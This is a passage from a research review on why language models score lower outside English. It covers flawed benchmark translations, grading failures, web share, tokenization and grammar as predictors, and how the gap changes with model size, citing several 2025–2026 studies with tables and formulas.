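The models answered 73.0% of these questions correctly in English and 58.9% in translation. By a regression estimate, translation errors account for about 30% of this 14-point gap. The estimate is uncertain because the regression measures an association, and badly translated questions could also be hard for other reasons. All the languages are European, so the result provides little evidence about Swahili or Marathi.

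When the team used the formula to predict each model's accuracy without translation errors, every model gained about 1 to 4.6 points and the ranking stayed almost the same. A leaderboard based on translated tests can therefore be a fair guide to which model is best but still overstate how much worse all the models do outside English.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a simple check for translation errors that compares the numbers in all translations of a problem. In one problem, eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, but in the Chinese version every apartment is vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. The check misses errors that don't change any numbers in the text, such as a missing "not".

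### Whether machine translation widens or narrows the gap

If machine translation only added errors, it would always make the gap look too large. Older comparisons of human and machine translation are mostly consistent with this. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of factual knowledge in 31 languages, all 11 models had lower average scores on machine translations than on human ones, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The models ranked in almost the same order on both. However, scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu tended to be higher on the machine translations.

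Machine translation tends to damage tests most in low-resource languages. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions, and compares machine translations with versions that people adapted to each language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher on the adapted Yoruba version than on the machine-translated one, while the two Spanish versions gave similar results. Some of the Yoruba difference may come from the cultural adaptation, which changes more than the wording.

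Newer translations by language models can have the opposite effect. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to choose among fixed options and give each a probability. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from Belebele (reading comprehension) and XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

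Average scores were higher on the language model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of them. On Belebele, the gap relative to English was 4.7 points with human translation and 1.1 points with the language model's. On XNLI, the gaps were 10.0 and 4.1 points. The largest gaps shrank most, as in Tamil, where the Belebele gap fell from 15.3 points to 6.2.

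Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording, which makes it easier for other language models than text written by a person. If so, tests translated this way understate the gap a Tamil speaker would experience, since people don't write Tamil that closely follows English. Alternatively, the human translations may contain mistakes, as they did in MGSM, and the language model may have made fewer. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked which translation was more accurate.

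A model's training can also skew the comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that one model scored 95.6% on 250 Greek arithmetic problems translated by people and 90.7% on machine-translated ones. Three further-trained versions of it scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on the machine translations than on the human ones. Their extra training data came from the same family of commercial models that had translated the test, so it was probably in a similar style of Greek. Two of the three beat the original model by more than 4 points on the machine-translated problems, but all three scored 1.6 to 8.0 points below it on the human-translated ones.

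Filtering can also make the gap look too small. Torres-Camps and colleagues checked the Kangaroo problems by back-translation, which removes many faulty translations but also removes problems that are hard to translate into a given language. A model might find those problems the hardest to understand.

Having native speakers correct every problem avoids this. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) did so for 18 languages, starting from machine translations of PolyMath, a 500-problem mathematics test. The speakers revised all 500 problems in Uzbek and Kazakh, 126 in Amharic and fewer than 10 in Hindi. Scarcity of digital text explains only part of the variation, since Polish needed 427 revisions while Odia, an Indian language with far less text, needed fewer than 10. For Odia, the team used a translation system built for Indian languages, and each reviewer decided how much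 to change.

Even careful checking can introduce errors. *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*, by dardem, a member of the same project, lists errors in the original test, including a German problem with "35 weeks per week" and a Spanish entry that was actually in Vietnamese. It also proposes corrections to three official answers, but at least one of the corrections is wrong. That problem has 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and 12 fewer rabbits than dogs and cats together. The total is 60 + 120 + 168 = 348 pets, which matches the official answer, but the proposed correction is 195.

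### Answers that the grader can't find

Format failures can account for a large part of a gap. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) covers science and mathematics questions with images in six Indian languages. The grading program found no answer in 54.3% of the replies that Aya-Vision-8B, a small open-weight model, gave in Dravidian languages such as Tamil and Telugu. The model's drop from its English score was 13.2 points larger in these languages than in Indo-Aryan ones such as Hindi and Marathi. About two-thirds of that difference depended on how the program treated replies in which it found no answer.

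Among replies with a readable answer, the difference between the two families was at most 4.5 points for any of the eight models, and it was still positive for seven of them. This comparison is probably too generous to the models, because in some of the replies it leaves out, the model lost track of the problem or never finished, which is no use to the person who asked.

Format failures can also hide a gap. Hämmerl and colleagues required models to put the final answer in a box and limited each reply to 2,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash boxed an answer in only about a quarter of its replies, probably because it often ran out of tokens. It scored 6.3% in the high-resource languages and 6.1% in the 18 other languages. With scores that low, it is hard to tell whether the model reasons equally well in both groups.

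### Gaps that survive checking

Across the 27 models that Hämmerl and colleagues tested, the gap persisted after native speakers corrected the text. Models did on average 2.15 points worse in the newly added languages than in the high-resource ones, on a score that gives each of four difficulty levels twice the weight of the one below. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Chuvash and Amharic. These differences are small partly because most scores are low, with many models below 10% in every language.

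A stronger test needs problems that are easy to translate correctly but hard to solve. In *XLGoBench* (2026), Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, generated puzzles from short templates in English and six other languages. In one puzzle, keys lead from room to room, and the model must find where a long sequence of keys ends up. Each puzzle type needs only about five templates per prompt, so native speakers could check them all. Names are codes such as A1234, and the answer-format instructions are in English for every language, which rules out some of the failures described above.

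The team raised the difficulty of each puzzle in 20 steps, from a level that models always solved to one they never did. They then fitted a curve to the accuracy in each language and measured the gap where the curves lay furthest apart:

gap = f_English(c\*) − f_language(c\*),

where f is accuracy and c\* is the difficulty at which the difference is largest. For Gemini 3 Flash on the room puzzle, the gap was 53 points in Hindi, 48 in Japanese, 45 in Telugu and 28 in Chinese, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each. These are worst cases by design, and a user with an easier or harder puzzle would see a smaller gap.

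Mistranslation is an unlikely cause of the gap. At low difficulty the models got nearly everything right in every language, so they understood the templates. When the team translated the templates from the languages with the worst results back into English, the two Gemini models tested did about as well on them as on the original English.

The result also supports the warning about saturation. The team would have found no gap if they had used only the easy puzzles, and MGSM's problems are similarly easy for the strongest models.

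The remaining gaps only partly correlate with how much text is available in each language. Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps overall, but scores in Japanese, which has far more text, were also well below those in English on several puzzles. On a puzzle about finding the shortest chain of friends between two people, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English.

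## How closely does accuracy follow a language's share of the web?

Models usually answer more accurately in languages with more text on the web, but web share predicts accuracy well on some tests and badly on others. Torres-Camps and colleagues found strong rank correlations between the two on the Kangaroo problems. These correlations don't establish that scarce text causes lower accuracy, because languages with less text often differ in other ways too. Hindi, for example, has far fewer web pages than German, and it also has a different script and a grammar less like that of English. Enevoldsen and colleagues used their arithmetic problems in 15 languages to estimate several of these influences at once.

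### Estimating several influences together

The team picked languages so that the amount of text and the type of language varied separately. Icelandic, Danish, Dutch, German and English are all Germanic but have very different amounts of web text. The other ten are Arabic, Chinese, Estonian, French, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Marathi, Russian and Ukrainian.

A language's resource level is the logarithm of its number of pages in Common Crawl. The team used 103 grammatical features from the URIEL database, such as word order and case marking, to compute each language's typological distance from English.

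The team tested 35 open-weight models from nine families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven have an optional reasoning mode, in which they write a longer chain of thought before answering, and the team ran these with the mode on and off. Each of the 46 resulting configurations answered 30,000 problems, for a total of 1.38 million answers.

They then fitted a formula for the log-odds of a right answer. One part of it adds up the effects of measured features, such as the model's size and the language's resource level. The other part adds adjustments for whatever those features miss. A family of models may be better than its sizes suggest, a problem may be hard in every language, and a language may be harder than its page count suggests. In symbols,

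ln(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β·x + u_family + u_model + u_mode + u_problem + u_language + u_model×language,

where π is the probability of a right answer, x lists the measured features, β holds the effect of each feature and β₀ is a constant. The last term covers pairings, such as a model that does unusually badly in Icelandic. The method assumes that the adjustments of each kind follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates how widely each curve spreads. Statisticians call the β values fixed effects and the u values random effects, and a formula with both is a mixed-effects model.

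The study has more than a million answers but only 15 languages. Without u_language, the adjustment for language, the formula would count every answer in Marathi as new evidence about the effect of having few web pages, and the effect would look far more certain than data from 15 languages can justify.

The table gives the main effects. The team expressed the effects of numerical features per standard deviation to make them comparable. The last column shows how far each effect would move a model's chance of a right answer from 50%.

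| Feature | Size of the change | Effect in log-odds | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | +1.77 | 85% |
| Resource level | 7.3 times as many web pages | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning mode | on instead of off | +0.67 | 66% |
| Typological distance | one standard deviation further from English | −0.25 | 44% |

The study's results section gives an estimate of 1.88 for model size, but the full table of estimates and the conclusion both give 1.77. The 1.88 matches a separate fit without the reasoning setting.

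Resource level has the largest effect of the language features, about three times that of typological distance. The effect is smaller for larger models and for models that reason at length, with interactions of −0.27 for model size and −0.20 for reasoning mode. For a model of average size, about 7 billion parameters, a 7.3-fold increase in a language's web pages adds 0.77 to the log-odds. For a model with 25 billion parameters, it adds about 0.51, or about 0.31 if reasoning mode is also on.

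Part of the interaction with size could be a ceiling effect, because strong models have little room left to improve in English. A quarter of the scores were above 90%. When the team refitted the formula using only the 20 configurations that scored below 90% in English, the interaction shrank from −0.27 to −0.19. They conclude that a quarter to a third of the original interaction is a ceiling effect and that the rest is real. Only three models in this smaller set ran with reasoning both on and off, too few to check the interaction with reasoning.

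Neither model size nor reasoning helps as much for languages whose grammar is far from that of English. The interaction between distance and model size was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The interaction between distance and reasoning was 0.11, but it disappeared in some other versions of the formula.

The team also tested two simpler explanations for the gap. The first was that models had memorised the English problems, which come from GSM8K, a public test they may have seen in training. In that case, changing the names and numbers should have lowered English scores the most. It lowered them the least, by 1.7 points, compared with 5.5 points in Russian and 3.1 on average, and web share did not predict the size of the drop. The second was that metric units make the problems harder, but rewriting the English problems in metric units changed average scores by less than one point.

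### What a low-resource language costs in model size

Because the formula adds the effects of model size and web pages together, a larger model can make up for less text. Enevoldsen and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's parameters adds 0.99 to the log-odds and that doubling a language's web pages adds 0.25. One doubling of model size is then worth about four doublings of text. The estimates in their full table give slightly different numbers. One standard deviation is 1.87 doublings for model size and 2.86 for web pages, so

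1.77 / 1.87 ≈ 0.95 and 0.77 / 2.86 ≈ 0.27,

and one doubling of model size is worth about 3.5 doublings of text, or 11 times as much.

The team estimates that a model needs about three times as many parameters to do as well in Marathi as in English, so a 32-billion-parameter model would perform in Marathi like a 10-billion-parameter model in English.

Several model families score worse than this suggests. The team estimates that Qwen2.5-32B should do about as well in Marathi as Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B does in English, which is 92% to 95%, but it scored 72.0%. The next table compares large models in Marathi with small models from the same family in English.

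| Family | Large model in Marathi | Small model in English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 32B: 72.0% | 3B: 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72B: 80.2% | 3B: 81.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B: 86.7% | 4B: 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, reasoning off | 27B: 86.9% | 4B: 93.7% |

Each small model did at least as well in English as a model 7 to 24 times its size did in Marathi. The factor of three comes from a formula fitted to nine model families. These three families, which include several of the strongest models in the test, lose more in Marathi than the formula implies.

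### Predicting a language the formula has not seen

Adding page counts and grammar features to a formula that contained only model size reduced the variance of the language adjustments by 92%, so these features together explain nearly all of the differences in average difficulty between languages. But they reduced the model-by-language variance by only 23%. That variance measures how much particular models do unusually well or badly in particular languages.

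Icelandic was the lowest-scoring language for 10 of the 12 configurations of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, while Marathi was the lowest for all seven Qwen3.5 configurations. Web share was the same for both generations, so something in how the Qwen team trained them must have changed.

To test the formula on new data, the team left out one language at a time, refitted the formula on the other 14 and predicted the missing scores. The predictions were off by an average of 3.2 points for a language's average difficulty and 6.0 points for a particular model's score in that language. Assuming instead that a model would match its average score in the other languages gave errors of about 9 and 10 points. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.96, but much of that is because the models' average scores range from 5% to 95%.

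Testing the model on problems in the new language helps if there are enough of them. Compared with using no templates, the error for one model fell to 4.2 points with ten templates but rose to 8.4 points with one and 7.0 points with two.

### Where in a solution the errors arise

Each template comes with its calculations written out, so the team could look at three stages of a model's solution. They counted how many of the input numbers and how many of the intermediate results appeared anywhere in the model's reply, then checked whether the final answer was right.

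The effect of resource level grew at each stage, from 0.32 log-odds for the input numbers to 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. (An appendix table gives 0.30, 0.42 and 0.71 from a fit without reasoning mode.) The effect of typological distance also grew, from −0.08 to −0.15 and −0.25. Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages reduce accuracy at every stage, not only in reading the question.

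The effect of resource level grew across the stages partly because a right final answer usually requires the earlier stages to be right, so small losses add up. The effect of model size grew even faster, from 0.49 to 1.88 in the appendix table, so resource level matters most relative to size at the first stage, when models pick up the numbers. Some failures at the final stage are errors of format. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, and the share of replies that did so ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi.

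### Models with published training mixtures

If training text causes the accuracy gaps between languages, models trained on less English should have smaller gaps. The OLMo, EuroLLM and Apertus models allow a direct comparison because their pretraining mixtures are public. The table gives the accuracy of the largest instruction-following model in each family, and "other languages" is the average of the other 14.

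| Model | English in pretraining text | Score in English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 90% | 90.1% | 57.5% | 32.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 90% | 96.4% | 73.2% | 23.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 50% | 63.0% | 50.1% | 12.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 40% | 22.7% | 58.5% | −35.8 |

The gap shrinks as the share of English falls. Averaged over every model in each family, it is 41.7 points for OLMo 2, 25.0 for Olmo 3, 7.0 for EuroLLM and −20.7 for Apertus. The EuroLLM average includes a tiny model that scored below 1% in every language. Without that model, the gap is about 10 points.

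But EuroLLM's gap is smaller because its English is weaker. Olmo 3.1 beats it by 23 points in the other languages too. Apertus 70B scored 23% in English, where the formula predicts 75% from its size, so its negative gap probably reflects a fault specific to that model. The two OLMo generations have the same share of English, but their gaps differ by 17 points. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that the families also differ in post-training and in how recent they are, and that it is hard to draw conclusions about training mixtures from them.

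### Tests on which web share predicts little

Studies of other tests and languages give weaker relationships. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in 21 European languages next to each language's share of Common Crawl. The model scored 81% on arithmetic problems in Swedish, which has 0.63% of pages, and 69% in Polish, which has 1.68%. It also scored higher in Estonian, which has 0.14%, than in Spanish or German.

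In their figures for all 21 languages, the rank correlation between web share and arithmetic accuracy is only 0.28. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it is 0.90 for the same model and languages. The team suggests that continuing a passage takes more knowledge of the specific language, while arithmetic transfers more easily between languages. Faults in the machine-translated test may also have weakened the correlation for arithmetic. Each of the 21 languages has at least 0.1% of web pages, so the comparison leaves out the languages with the largest losses in accuracy.

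*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) found that the models it tested did not do best in English. Native-speaking linguists adapted 40 short English items into 11 other languages. One item states that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers asked three models and 40 native speakers of each language for one-word answers.

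The speakers were right 94% to 98% of the time in every language. The table gives the models' accuracy. The page shares come from a separate study of 37 languages by Guo and Sasano, in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*

| Language | Share of crawled pages | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.72% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Russian | 6.03% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
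| German | 5.41% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| Japanese | 5.08% | 59% | 59% | 51% |
| Chinese | 5.06% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Spanish | 4.52% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 2.42% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Dutch | 1.82% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Turkish | 1.19% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Arabic | 0.68% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 0.56% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Catalan | 0.19% | 92% | 87% | 77% |

Across 12 languages, the rank correlation between web share and accuracy is 0.08 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Grok-3 and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3, all far below the 0.59 needed for significance. English ranked sixth in accuracy for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Catalan, which has less than 0.5% as many web pages, ranked above English in both. Japanese ranked last in all three models, although it has more pages than Spanish.

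Moskvina and colleagues measured language size by number of speakers, not web share, and found that it mattered more for languages with non-Latin scripts. Their best predictor was closeness to Spanish, but they included it because Spanish had scored highest, so it was likely to predict accuracy well. Their formula does not adjust for each language, which makes effects estimated from 12 languages look far more certain than they are. Web share still does not easily explain the Romance languages' high scores, and the team suggests that tokenizers may suit those languages better.

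Unlike arithmetic, this test depends on one detail, who did what to whom, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The result is therefore evidence about reading more than about reasoning.

*Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 894 questions based on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. A typical puzzle gives a few words or sentences in a language probably unfamiliar to contestants, together with translations, and asks them to work out the rules and apply them. The questions cover 75 languages, most with extremely little digital text. The models' accuracy in a language was almost unrelated to its number of speakers or Google search results. The exceptions were a few languages with far more text, such as Catalan, Basque, Georgian and Turkish.

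This is weak evidence against a link between web share and accuracy. The prompt contains everything needed to solve a puzzle, so a model doesn't have to know the language beforehand. When the team removed that information, the accuracy of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, fell from 24% to 1%. If web text helps a model mainly by teaching it the language, we would expect accuracy on these puzzles to stay flat as web share changes. Low scores also make a trend hard to detect, since Claude 3 Opus was the only model above 15%. The result does show that models can do some reasoning about a language they barely know when the prompt supplies the grammar.

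### Tokens, scripts and grammar as predictors

Tokenization is the most common alternative to web share as an explanation for differences in accuracy. Text in a language with a high token premium takes more tokens to encode, and those tokens are less meaningful. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that token premiums vary widely between languages regardless of the algorithm used to build the tokenizer.

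Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested whether accuracy on exam questions in 16 African languages falls as the number of tokens per word rises. They fitted a straight line for each of ten models on each of five subjects. All 50 lines sloped downwards, 24 significantly. Twelve remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and in those 12 accuracy was 8 to 18.5 points lower for each extra token per word. In elementary mathematics, the slope remained significant for only three of the ten models.

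Lundin and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of how much training text a language has. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from text, so it has few tokens for a language with little text and splits its words into more pieces. To address this, Enevoldsen and colleagues compared each model's tokenizer with other models' tokenizers on the same language. A model's accuracy was almost unaffected when its tokenizer was worse than the others (−0.04, not significant), but this comparison can't detect a disadvantage that all the tokenizers share. Tokens per word also rise with typological distance (correlation 0.8), so the effect Enevoldsen and colleagues report for distance may partly be an effect of tokenization. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, also links distance to tokens per word, because a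 more distant language shares fewer pieces of vocabulary with the others.

Script looks like a strong predictor only when grammar is left out of the comparison. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added script to their formula, its effect was close to zero (−0.03), and the effect of typological distance barely changed. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for transfer, which is how much a model's ability in one language carries over to another. Language pairs that share a script transfer better on average, but script alone predicted the transfer scores hardly better than chance, while grammatical features predicted them well.

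Sánchez and colleagues directly tested the effect of script by rewriting 16 Linguini puzzles in other alphabets. Claude 3 Opus averaged 86% on the originals, 65% in Greek letters, 56% in Cyrillic and 39% in Armenian. The drop is probably exaggerated, because the team chose puzzles on which the model had scored at least 75%, and some of those scores were lucky. The rewriting was also crude, replacing letters one or two at a time.

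Guo and Sasano tested six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-ProX, the exam questions that Xuan and colleagues translated. In five of the six, a language's distance from English in sentence structure predicted accuracy better than its share of web pages did. Across the models, the rank correlation with accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.78 for share of web pages and between −0.54 and −0.91 for distance from English.

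This seems to contradict Enevoldsen and colleagues, who found that resource level mattered three times as much as distance. The choice of languages probably explains some of the difference. Guo and Sasano left out every language with less than 0.1% of crawled pages because the counts might be unreliable. That excluded Icelandic and Marathi, where accuracy fell most in the arithmetic study. Among languages that all have a fair amount of text, differences in the amount matter less, and the effects of grammar are easier to see.

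Guo and Sasano also combined the two predictors for each language l in a single score,

f(l) = α × 10 × (1 − distance) + (1 − α) × log₁₀(pages),

where α sets the weight of grammar. The combined score reached rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.90 on MMLU-ProX and usually beat either predictor alone. They chose the α that gave the highest correlation on the same data, so the combination could hardly have done worse than its parts. Its main use is in explaining outliers. Korean did worse in their translation test than its page count suggested, and its great distance from English in sentence structure accounts for the difference.

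Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, compared more predictors across seven open-weight models. Their reasoning tests cover 62 languages and include two sets of arithmetic problems and four tests of reading and common sense. After allowing for the model and the test, languages typically differed from the average by 8.8 points. Also allowing for script, language family, resource class and distance from English reduced this to 2.1 points, so these four factors together accounted for 92% of the variance between languages. The 92% happens to match the figure from Enevoldsen and colleagues, but its uncertainty range is wide, from 73% to 99%.

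The strongest single predictor was how similarly a model's internal activations arrange the same set of sentences in English and in the other language. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity went with 9.4 points more accuracy on the reasoning tests, compared with 3.7 points for resource class. But a model trained on a lot of Swahili may come to represent it more like English, so training text may improve accuracy by increasing similarity. Uppadhyay and colleagues stress that all their estimates are correlations.

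They also suggest that studies disagree about the effect of tokens per word because it differs between models. Averaged over the seven models, tokens per word had no clear effect on reasoning, but the effect varied by about 6 points from one model to another, so the average hides losses in some of them.

### What web share leaves out

Some major languages rank differently under the two usual measures of web share. Turkish has more websites than Chinese but less than a quarter as many crawled pages. A rank correlation between accuracy and web share therefore depends on which measure researchers choose. The Kangaroo results use websites.

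Page counts also don't measure how much usable text the pages contain. Low-resource languages have a smaller proportion of usable text, and language-identification programs mislabel their pages more often, as Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge. Both problems make page counts overstate how much text these languages have, so a page counted as Marathi probably provides less training text than one counted as German.

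The largest unknown is how much text in each language developers used for training. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated this for several open-weight models by having each generate 100,000 texts with no prompt and counting the languages. This method assumes that the mix of languages in a model's output roughly matches the mix in its training data. For Llama 2, whose developers published their figures, the estimated order of languages matched the published order fairly well, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, but this comparison doesn't test the estimated percentages.

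All the models examined had much more English in their output than Common Crawl has in its pages. Llama 2's pretraining text was about 90% English, compared with about 40% of the crawl. Other languages therefore made up 10% of its text instead of 60%, so on average each had a sixth of the training share that its page count suggests. If developers reduce the other languages roughly in proportion, web share still ranks them correctly but understates how far they are behind English. If developers favour some languages, the ranking is wrong too. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that some pairings of model and language were about 5 points better or worse than any of their features predicted, and they attribute this to undisclosed choices about mixing and filtering text.

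Russian has more crawled pages than any language except English, yet the four models that Takase and Honda tested on MGSM scored 9 to 16 points lower in Russian than in English. Takase and Honda attribute the gap to English-heavy training, but part of it may come from the test, because they used the original version of MGSM, whose faulty problems lowered scores outside English.

They also questioned whether reasoning in a language depends mainly on training text in that language. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens it was trained on, and compared models trained on different amounts of Japanese. Scores on the Japanese versions of MGSM and MMLU-ProX rose with total training compute across all languages, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the compute used on Japanese text alone. Both relationships were loose,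 explaining about 60% of the variation between models, and the comparison covers only one language, which has plenty of text, and models of at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, reasoning in Japanese seems to have depended more on total training compute than on the compute used on Japanese text.

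## Does the gap shrink as models get larger?

Within most model families, larger models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy outside English. Some of this improvement is real, but much of it arises because the tests are too easy for large models. Their English scores are already near the maximum, so the gap narrows as their scores in other languages catch up. Other factors also matter, since models of about the same size can have gaps that differ by more than 35 points.

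### The first results, from 2022

The earliest evidence comes from MGSM, the arithmetic test that Peter and colleagues later corrected. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* and tested three sizes of Google's PaLM language model on it. Each prompt contained six solved examples in the language of the question, and the model wrote its reasoning in the same language.

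The team called a language high-resource if it made up more than 0.1% of PaLM's training text. English made up 78%. The other high-resource languages were German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and the low-resource ones were Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili.

| Parameters (billions) | English | Other high-resource | Low-resource | Gap, other high minus low | Gap, English minus low |
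|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 62 | 30.4% | 22.7% | 13.2% | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| 540 | 62.4% | 47.9% | 44.9% | 3.0 | 17.5 |

The largest model solved 46.0% of the problems in Bengali and 49.2% in German, although its training text contained almost 600 times as much German as Bengali. Shi and colleagues suggested that how well large models reason in a language may not depend mainly on how much of their training text is in that language.

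The results in the last column are less encouraging. English led the low-resource languages by the same number of points in the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter models, and its lead over Swahili grew from 21 points to 27. In log-odds, however, its lead over the low-resource languages fell from 1.06 to 0.71. Whether the gap shrinks, stays constant or grows therefore depends on which languages are compared and whether it is measured in points or log-odds.

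The 3-point gap is uncertain. With 250 problems, a single language's score has a margin of error of about 6 points. Peter and colleagues also found that faulty problems and grading lowered scores more in French than in any other language, so the measured high-resource average may be too low and the true gap may be larger.

### Larger models with larger gaps

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, compared smaller and larger models from the same families on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, science, programming and the use of software tools. The tasks cover 17 languages, and for almost all of them three native speakers independently corrected a machine translation of each item. The team measured the gap between English and the other languages as

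GAP = Σ max(s(English) − s(l), 0) / (n − 1),

where s(l) is the model's score in language l, n is the number of languages and the sum runs over every language except English. A language in which the model beats English counts as zero. If a model scores 60 in English, 65 in Korean and 40 in Swahili, its GAP is 10, whereas the plain average difference is 7.5. The distinction matters because some models do beat their English scores, as Qwen 2.5 did in Korean on the science questions.

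Larger models nearly always had higher average scores, but in most families the larger model had the smaller GAP on only slightly more than half of the tasks. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the 9-billion-parameter model had a smaller GAP than the 27-billion-parameter model on most tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not reliably reduce the differences between languages.

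Their count gives a difference of 0.1 points the same weight as a difference of 10 points, and it includes tasks that the smaller models could hardly do. The science questions, for example, have four answer options, so guessing gives about 25%. Averaged over the 17 languages, Llama 3.1 scored 23.8% with 8 billion parameters and 35.8% with 70 billion. The smaller model did no better than guessing, so its accuracy could hardly be lower outside English. A larger GAP for the bigger model would partly reflect an ability that the smaller one lacked in every language.

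### How saturation shrinks a gap

As accuracy approaches a test's maximum score, the gap can shrink even if the larger model is no better at handling scarce training text, because the same difference in log-odds becomes a smaller difference in accuracy. A small change in log-odds changes an accuracy p by about p(1 − p) times that amount, so a difference of 0.1 in log-odds equals about 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, 1.6 at 80% and 0.4 at 96%.

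Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated how the number of web pages in a language and the size of a model affect accuracy on arithmetic problems. For a model of average size, 7.3 times as many web pages add 0.77 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Having 3.6 times as many parameters adds 1.77, and it also reduces the effect of web pages from 0.77 to 0.50.

Suppose that a model of average size scores 80% in a language with an average number of pages. Its log-odds are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. In a language with 7.3 times fewer pages they are

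1.39 − 0.77 = 0.62,

which is an accuracy of 65%. A model 3.6 times as large has log-odds of

1.39 + 1.77 = 3.16

in the first language, or 96%. For this model the effect of web pages is 0.77 − 0.27 = 0.50, so its log-odds in the second language are

3.16 − 0.50 = 2.66,

or 93%. The gap has fallen from 15 points to 2.5.

Without the interaction, the larger model would lose the full 0.77 in the second language and score 92%, leaving a gap of 4.3 points. The gap would still have shrunk by about 11 of the 12.6 points even if increasing model size did not especially benefit low-resource languages. The interaction accounts for the other 2 points, though this is probably an overestimate because part of the interaction is a ceiling effect.

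Speakers of the second language still benefit from the larger model, which gives them about 7 wrong answers in 100, compared with 35 from the smaller one. But the gap would probably widen again on harder problems. If the larger model scored only 50% in the first language and the effect of web pages stayed at 0.50, it would score 38% in the second, a gap of 12 points.

The scores of actual models show the same pattern. The next table gives the scores of seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the problems of Enevoldsen and colleagues. The last column gives the difference between the log-odds of the English score and the log-odds of the average score in the other 14 languages.

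| Parameters (billions) | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.6% | 3.0% | 35.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 56.0% | 17.0% | 39.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 81.5% | 50.7% | 30.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 97.4% | 88.5% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 72 | 97.5% | 90.7% | 6.8 | 1.4 |

Between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the gap falls by 24 percentage points, but in log-odds it stays between 1.3 and 1.6. The ratio of mistakes in the other languages to mistakes in English rises from 2.7 to 3.7. Similarly, Gemma 3's gap falls from 15.8 points to 5.8 between 4 and 27 billion parameters, while its log-odds gap stays at about 1.0.

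In Qwen3, the next generation of Qwen, the log-odds gap does shrink with size when reasoning mode is off, from 1.6 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.95 at 32 billion. So in this family, larger size seems to help the other languages in particular.

Converting average scores to log-odds is cruder than fitting a formula that adjusts for each problem and language. It is also imprecise for scores near 100%. For example, changing an English score of 97.5% by one point changes the log-odds by about 0.4. The table is therefore no reason to reject the interaction that Enevoldsen and colleagues found, but it suggests that part of the interaction comes from the smallest models, which have by far the largest log-odds gaps.

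### Weak models at the bottom of the scale

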